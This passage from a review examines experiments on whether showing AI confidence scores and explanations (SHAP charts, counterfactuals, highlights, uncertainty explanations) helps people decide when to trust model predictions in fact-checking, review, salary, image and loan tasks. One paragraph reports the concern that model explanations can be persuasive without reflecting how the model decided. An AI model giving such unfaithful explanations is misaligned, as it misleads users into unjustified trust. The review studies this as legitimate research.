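| Uncertainty explanation | 57.9% | 45.7% | 12.2 points |

The gap was smallest with the explanations meant to convey uncertainty, but the groups did not differ significantly (p = .749). The difference between two of these gaps has a rough margin of error of 12 points, so uncertainty explanations could have narrowed the gap by as much as 20 points or widened it by about 3. A large benefit is therefore unlikely. The type of explanation also did not significantly change how much more often people used correct verdicts than wrong ones.

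One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Qwen2.5 judged this false, with 31% certainty. A headline in the evidence stated that a professor had not said this, and quoted the words "never generate" from the claim. According to the uncertainty explanation, the headline raised the model's certainty by contradicting the claim, but lowered it because the quoted words matched the claim. A careful reader could see that the second reason was a mistake and that the verdict deserved more trust. Other readers might have been confused, and one participant described some explanations as "very contradictory".

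The displayed 31% was easy to misread because it was a certainty score calculated from entropy, not a probability. If true and false are the only possible verdicts, the model must give its chosen verdict a probability of at least 50%. If the designers subtracted the entropy in bits from 1, a certainty of 31% would mean a probability of about 82%. A participant who took the score for a probability would have thought the verdict was probably wrong.

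The explanations may have added little because participants could open two evidence documents beside each claim. They reported using the evidence in 67.8% of decisions and the certainty score in 31.0%. People without explanations were more likely to open every document (83%) than those who read explanations of the verdict (57%) or the uncertainty (55%). The explanations thus partly replaced checking the evidence, but they did not significantly increase reliance on wrong verdicts.

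### Newer models and visible reasoning

None of the models in these experiments is among today's strongest. People will probably respond to hedges and length in the same way when they read newer models' explanations, because these responses are habits of readers. But each round of training may change how certain a model sounds by default and how closely its wording matches its confidence.

Marusich and colleagues also gave their prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Measures of sentiment and persuasiveness differed in size from GPT-4o's but followed a similar pattern across the three styles. The researchers therefore expect people to react in much the same way, but did not repeat the experiment with the newer texts.

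*Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones, though still overconfident on open-ended questions. Greater accuracy could also shrink the gap between readers' trust and the model's accuracy without helping readers tell which answers to doubt. Even if they trusted every answer equally, their trust would be closer to the model's average accuracy.

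Some systems also show the reasoning they generate before answering. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this chain-of-thought reasoning as a separate form of explanation. It comes before the answer and can affect it, so reasoning that alternates between two possibilities might reflect real uncertainty in the model. But Sun warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision, and can then give users unjustified confidence. Reasoning text is also often long, and length alone could reassure readers. An experimenter could control for length by showing people equally long reasoning for high- and low-confidence answers and asking them to estimate the model's confidence in each.

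## What changes when confidence is displayed or explained

A loan officer who sees that the model gives repayment a probability of 0.58 does not have to infer that figure from bars, similar borrowers or the tone of a note. To be useful, an explanation shown with the score has to add something else. It could help him act on the score or notice when a high-confidence prediction is wrong, or it could only improve his understanding of the model without changing his decisions.

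An experimenter can measure what an explanation adds by showing everyone the confidence score but only some people the explanation, as Warren and colleagues did in their fact-checking experiment. If the score alone leads people to follow confident predictions more than uncertain ones, designers have less reason to use explanations for that purpose.

### Explanations beside a calibrated score

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* compared groups of about 100 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. In each task, one group worked alone, another saw a model's answer and its confidence, and the others also saw an explanation.

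The researchers picked cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. It was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and 65% of the 20 law questions. Copying the model would have worked well in Zhang and colleagues' income task, but on the reviews it would have lost people the extra bonus, which required more than 90% correct. The model's raw confidence on the reviews was poorly calibrated, so the researchers corrected it before showing it to anyone.

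One type of explanation highlighted the words that most supported the model's answer. Another also used a second colour to highlight the words that supported the opposite answer. For the law questions, the explanations were short arguments that one of the researchers wrote or adapted from a study guide.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the model's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, which was also better than the model alone. Adding highlights for the predicted answer gave 88%, which was not a significant difference (p = .24). No explanation significantly improved accuracy over the answer and confidence score alone on any of the three tasks, even when a researcher chose the highlighted passages by hand.

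The averages hide some changes in accuracy. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining only the model's answer tended to raise accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong. This matches explanation A in the earlier example, and displaying a confidence score did not prevent it. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy on the model's mistakes by 5%. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, and they learned the right answer after every case, so they may have noticed the model's obvious mistakes and become wary of it. In a sample of comments, 30% of participants on the book reviews said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 11% on the law questions.

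The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation that changed with the model's confidence. The screen always showed the evidence for the model's answer, and it added the evidence for the other answer when confidence fell below the median, which was about 89% on the reviews. For example, the model wrongly classified one book review as positive with 62.7% confidence, so the screen highlighted the review's most positive sentence and, as a counterargument, its most negative one.

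People agreed with low-confidence predictions less often when they saw the counterargument than when they saw only the supporting evidence. Both groups saw the same confidence scores, so they could already tell which predictions were doubtful. The counterargument seems to have made people more willing to act on that doubt. This may be something an explanation can add to a score, although the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

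Final accuracy did not improve. The researchers suggest this may be because people still had to spot the model's confident mistakes, and had to find the right answer themselves when they rejected a low-confidence prediction. The second reason probably mattered more on the reviews, because only one of the 25 high-confidence predictions in each set was wrong, compared with seven of the 25 low-confidence ones.

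Participants still liked the better explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the adaptive version with hand-picked passages found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the score.

### Accuracy without understanding, and understanding without accuracy

Explanations may still be worth showing to aid understanding. *Why not both?* measured both outcomes in its salary experiment, with four groups of about 28 people. The first group saw only the model's prediction, and the second also saw its confidence. The third saw both of these and the model's recall for each answer, which is the share of people in a salary class whom the model classifies correctly. The fourth saw all of this plus two SHAP charts, one for the individual case and one for the model as a whole.

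Final accuracy was significantly above the model's 75% in every group except the one shown only predictions. But the two groups given the most information had also been more accurate before receiving any help, so their final scores are misleading. Only the group shown predictions alone and the group shown predictions with confidence scores improved significantly on their own first answers. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that recall figures or explanations raised accuracy beyond what a confidence score achieved.

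The results were very different when participants answered nine questions at the end to test their understanding of the model. Asked which fact had most affected the model's prediction in a particular case, 64.3% of those who had seen explanations answered correctly, and nobody in the other three groups did. The explanation group also did better than the prediction-only group at naming the facts that mattered most overall, picking a change that would flip a prediction, and working out what the model would predict for a new person.

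It did no better at judging whether a given prediction was wrong, which is the ability closest to what a loan officer needs. A person can learn from the charts that marital status strongly affects the prediction and that longer hours raise it, but still not know which of the model's answers to reject.

People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to what they had learned. Those who saw explanations rated their understanding higher than the groups that saw scores or scores and recall, but not significantly higher than the group that saw only predictions. The paper suggests that people who saw only predictions projected their own reasoning onto the model, while seeing a score reminded the other groups that the model was uncertain.

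Participants who saw only predictions and scores rated their reliance 19.4% higher when the model was confident than when it was not. Among those who also saw explanations, reliance hardly varied with confidence. It varied just as little in the group that saw scores and recall without explanations, so the recall figures are a more likely cause than the explanations distracting people from the score.

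Showing recall beside a confidence score can mislead users. Recall is the share of a class's actual members that the model classifies correctly, but the paper describes it as the model's success rate when predicting that class, which is precision. Suppose 75 of 100 people earn less than $100,000 and 25 earn more, and the model correctly classifies 69 of the lower earners and 14 of the higher earners. Its recall for high earners is 14 out of 25, or 56%. It predicts a high salary 20 times and is right 14 times, so its precision is 70%. A user who takes the 56% as the chance that a "more than $100,000" prediction is right will trust that prediction too little.

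The figures did affect behaviour. When people were unsure and the model was confident, those who saw recall switched to "less than $100,000" in 89% of cases and to "more than $100,000" in 41%. Among those who saw only the score, the rates were 60% and 57%. These percentages come from few decisions, but they suggest that people can rely on a single figure for a whole class instead of the score for the individual prediction.

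### The same classifiers with and without scores

A displayed score can also make decisions worse. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 people sorted 192 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Participants gave a first answer, saw advice from an image classifier, gave a final answer, and then learned the correct answer. Each participant worked with one of three classifiers, which were less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. About half the participants assigned to each classifier saw its confidence.

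| Classifier | Effect of displaying confidence on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect on the odds of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About as accurate | No significant effect | 41% higher |
| More accurate | 14% higher | 30% lower |

The effects on accuracy are smaller than they look when stated as odds. If people would otherwise have been right 80% of the time, displaying confidence would lower that to about 75% with the worst classifier and raise it to about 82% with the best.

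With the best classifier, people who saw confidence switched less and were right more often. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that those who were sure of their own answer could keep it when they saw that the classifier was unsure. Without scores, people may have followed it too readily because it was usually right. With the worst classifier, people who saw confidence switched more and were right less often. Its scores were also the least calibrated, so they may have misled people. This can't be confirmed from the experiment, because accuracy and calibration varied together. A test would need two equally accurate classifiers that differ in calibration.

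The confidence display also showed people the classifier's other candidates, because it shaded all 16 categories by probability. The other groups saw only the top answer. If the classifier gave "bear" 45% and "dog" 40%, someone who had first answered "cat" could switch to "dog", which the top answer alone would not have suggested. Some of the extra switching may therefore have been towards runners-up. The six groups had only 20 to 24 people each. Each person made 192 decisions, and the paper describes no adjustment for this, so its margins of error are probably too narrow.

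### Scores with different kinds of explanation

If some types of explanation made people more sensitive to a displayed confidence score, the reliance gap would vary by type. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested for this with 288 people in a loan task. After eight practice loans with feedback, participants accepted or rejected eight more without it. One of the six groups had no AI. The other five saw a model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four of those five also saw an explanation, with a different type for each group: three similar applicants, a SHAP chart, an if-then rule, or three counterfactuals.

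High confidence more than tripled the odds that people agreed with the model. Agreement averaged about 84% on the four high-confidence loan predictions and 61% on the four low-confidence ones. The effect of confidence did not differ significantly between explanation types, so people seem to have responded to the confidence score similarly whatever appeared beside it.

The 23-point gap is a rough figure, because agreement on the four doubtful predictions ranged from 44% to 72% depending on the loan, and no group saw the model's predictions without the score. The score was also hard to interpret. Like Warren and colleagues' certainty score, it was calculated from entropy and was not a probability, and it went as low as 9%. A participant who saw "9% confidence" beside an applicant's file could easily have concluded that the model was almost certainly wrong.

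People also used the explanation less when the model's confidence was high. They always ranked the applicant's details as most important. For high-confidence predictions, they ranked the model's prediction, confidence and accuracy second and the explanation last. For low-confidence predictions, the explanation's rank did not differ significantly from that of the model's prediction, confidence and accuracy. The explanation's low rank at high confidence should worry designers who hope explanations will expose confident mistakes.

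Counterfactuals had the most promising results of the four. The coefficients in the paper's exploratory regression imply that counterfactuals made people less likely to follow wrong predictions and hardly changed how often they followed right ones, assuming the baseline is a wrong prediction shown without an explanation. The effect on wrong predictions, 0.87 in log-odds, would reduce agreement from 80% to about 63%. People would then be following predictions more selectively, whereas explanations in most of these experiments made them more likely to follow predictions in general. But this result is based on three wrong predictions, and participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP charts.

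*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), by the same researchers, combined data from 146 people in the loan study with data from 96 people in a study of job applications. It compared feature contributions for a single case with "model-centric" explanations. In the loan task, the model-centric explanation was the if-then rule, which the software generated separately for each loan, so the comparison is only partly between local and global explanations.

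For predictions that were correct, their coefficients imply these rates of agreement:

| | Low confidence | High confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-centric explanation | 49% | 73% | 24 points |
| Feature contributions | 59% | 81% | 22 points |

Feature contributions raised agreement with correct predictions at both levels of confidence (p = .030) and barely changed the gap in agreement between the levels (p = .73 for the interaction). This part of the analysis leaves out wrong predictions, so it cannot show whether people judged better or just agreed more.

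In a separate analysis of wrong predictions with low confidence, the effect of feature contributions depended on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Feature contributions made low scorers less likely to copy the model and high scorers more likely to. The evidence is weak (133 decisions, p = .041), and the reported effect sizes are inconsistent. According to the text, copying among low scorers fell from 28% to 11%, but the coefficients for the job task imply a fall from 81% to 62%. The higher figures are more believable because the first loan paper recorded 72% agreement with its one wrong low-confidence prediction. Both papers use the loan data, so the second is not an independent replication of the effect of confidence.

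### Explanations that show uncertainty

A designer can build uncertainty into the explanation itself instead of putting a score beside it. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) does this for measurements that may be wrong, such as a faulty sensor reading. Its "show" method draws many plausible values for the uncertain input, calculates the input's contribution for each value, and displays the spread around that input's bar. Its "suppress" method shortens the bars of uncertain inputs and shifts weight to more reliable ones.

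In one example, the model rates a wine's quality, but the measurement of its alcohol content could be off by one percentage point. Suppression shrinks the contribution of alcohol from +2.5 to +1.3 and that of vinegar taint, which is also uncertain, from −1.2 to −0.5. The other three contributions change from −0.4, +0.5 and +0.9 to −0.3, +0.7 and +1.4. All five add up to 2.3 before suppression and 2.6 after, so a user who relied on the total would get a different impression of the same prediction.

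Wang and colleagues report that showing the uncertainty helped people understand the system, but slowed them down and did not improve their decisions. Moderate suppression increased trust, confidence and the quality of decisions. The bars in the suppressed chart agree better with the model on average across the values that the uncertain input might really have, even though the chart appears to contain less information about what could be wrong. Users can also switch back to the original chart.

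Neither method displays the model's confidence. In the earlier loan model, the nurse's log-odds of repaying were 0.4 and the teacher's were 2.0. If the bank knows each income only to within 5,000, the log-odds could shift by up to 0.5 either way. The nurse's probability of repaying could then be anywhere from 48% to 71%, so a better measurement might reverse the prediction, while the teacher's would stay between 82% and 92%. Their income bars would have the same spread, so the loan officer also needs the total or the score to compare that spread with the distance to the decision boundary.

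Suppressing the bar without changing the model could also mislead users, because the nurse's chart would make her income look less important while the prediction still depended on it as much as before. Wang and colleagues also propose retraining the model to depend less on uncertain inputs, which avoids this problem.

Newen and colleagues tested global explanations of uncertainty in 2025. Such an explanation might show that the model is generally unsure about self-employed applicants. The loan officer could use it for a particular loan only if he could tell how it applies to that applicant. The study's comparison of trust in better and worse models does not test whether users can do this.

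### When acting on confidence improves decisions

Displayed scores make it possible to test the fourth premise by itself, because users don't have to extract the confidence first. Suppose a user follows the model's confident predictions and relies on his own judgement for the doubtful ones. Then

gain over always following the model = share of doubtful cases × (his accuracy − the model's accuracy on them)

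gain over always deciding alone = share of confident cases × (the model's accuracy − his accuracy on them)

The combination outperforms both the user alone and the model alone only if both gains are positive. The score has to separate cases where the model is reliable from cases where it is not, and the user has to do better than the model where the model is unreliable.

The review tasks in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* came close to meeting both conditions. The model was right on 24 of the 25 reviews above its median confidence (96%) and 18 of the 25 below it (72%). If people were 82% accurate on both halves of the beer reviews, following the model on the confident half and their own judgment on the other would give 89%, the same accuracy as the group shown scores. Judging every review in the doubtful half correctly would raise that to 98%. Most of the remaining improvement would therefore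 have to come from helping people solve doubtful cases, which neither a clearer score nor an argument for the model's answer does.

On the eight loans in Cau and Spano's first study, the model was less accurate when it was more confident. It was right on two of its four high-confidence predictions and three of its four low-confidence ones, a mix the researchers chose to study how people respond to mistakes. A participant who accepted every high-confidence prediction and reversed every low-confidence one would have been right on three loans, while one who always followed the model would have been right on five. Participants' average accuracy was about 52%. They relied on high-confidence predictions more than low-confidence ones, by 23 points. That gap would normally be a good sign, but here it led people to reject correct advice. The lack of a large accuracy gain in such a study is therefore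 weak evidence about whether users can read or act on confidence.

A confidence score can rank predictions correctly and still mislead people about which ones to trust. In the review tasks, some participants said they distrusted the model below a certain confidence, on average 83% for beer reviews and 89% for book reviews. Suppose a model's confidence is 95% on 100 loans, of which it gets 70 right, and 85% on another 100, of which it gets 55 right. A loan officer who is right 65% of the time in both groups and trusts anything above 83% will follow every prediction and get 125 right. He would get 130 right by ignoring the model and 135 by following only its 95% predictions. Feedback could teach him a better threshold, but it is not reliable. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues gave participants feedback on all 192 images, and they were still less accurate when they saw the worst classifier's confidence.

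How much people gain from seeing a model's answer and confidence depends on where they make mistakes as well as how many they make. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, seeing both improved accuracy by 20.1% on the law questions but only 2.2% on the book reviews, relative to people working alone. The model was right about many of the law questions that people found hard but few of the hard book reviews. People therefore had less to gain from its advice on the reviews, even though its overall accuracy on them was close to theirs.

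*Why not both?* more directly separates cases by whether the person and the model were confident. In three of the four groups, model assistance significantly raised accuracy when people were unsure and the model was confident. When people were confident and the model was not, accuracy barely changed because people kept their own answers. When both were confident, accuracy fell slightly, and the fall was significant only among those who saw explanations. The paper suggests that a high confidence score and an explanation together may have persuaded people to abandon correct answers.

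One of the three groups that improved saw no confidence scores. Its members knew only that they were unsure themselves, and they improved by deferring to a model that happened to be confident and usually right, so they did not need to know the model's confidence. Knowing it would matter more when people are unsure and the model also has low confidence, because someone who defers out of self-doubt cannot tell these cases from the ones where the model is likely to be right.

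In practice, an officer who doubts a prediction can ask for another payslip or pass the file to a colleague instead of choosing between the model's answer and his own. Acting on low confidence could therefore improve decisions even if his unaided judgement is no better than the model's. Most of these experiments would miss that benefit because they allowed only two responses.

Before it displays any scores, a bank can check the conditions by asking officers to judge past applications without the model, sorting those applications by the model's confidence, and comparing the officers' accuracy with the model's in each band. If the officers do better than the model in the lowest band, showing the score should help. If they do worse, those applications need more information instead. The comparison covers only loans the bank granted, because it doesn't know the outcomes for applicants it turned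 away, and these may include many on whom the model and the officers would do worst.
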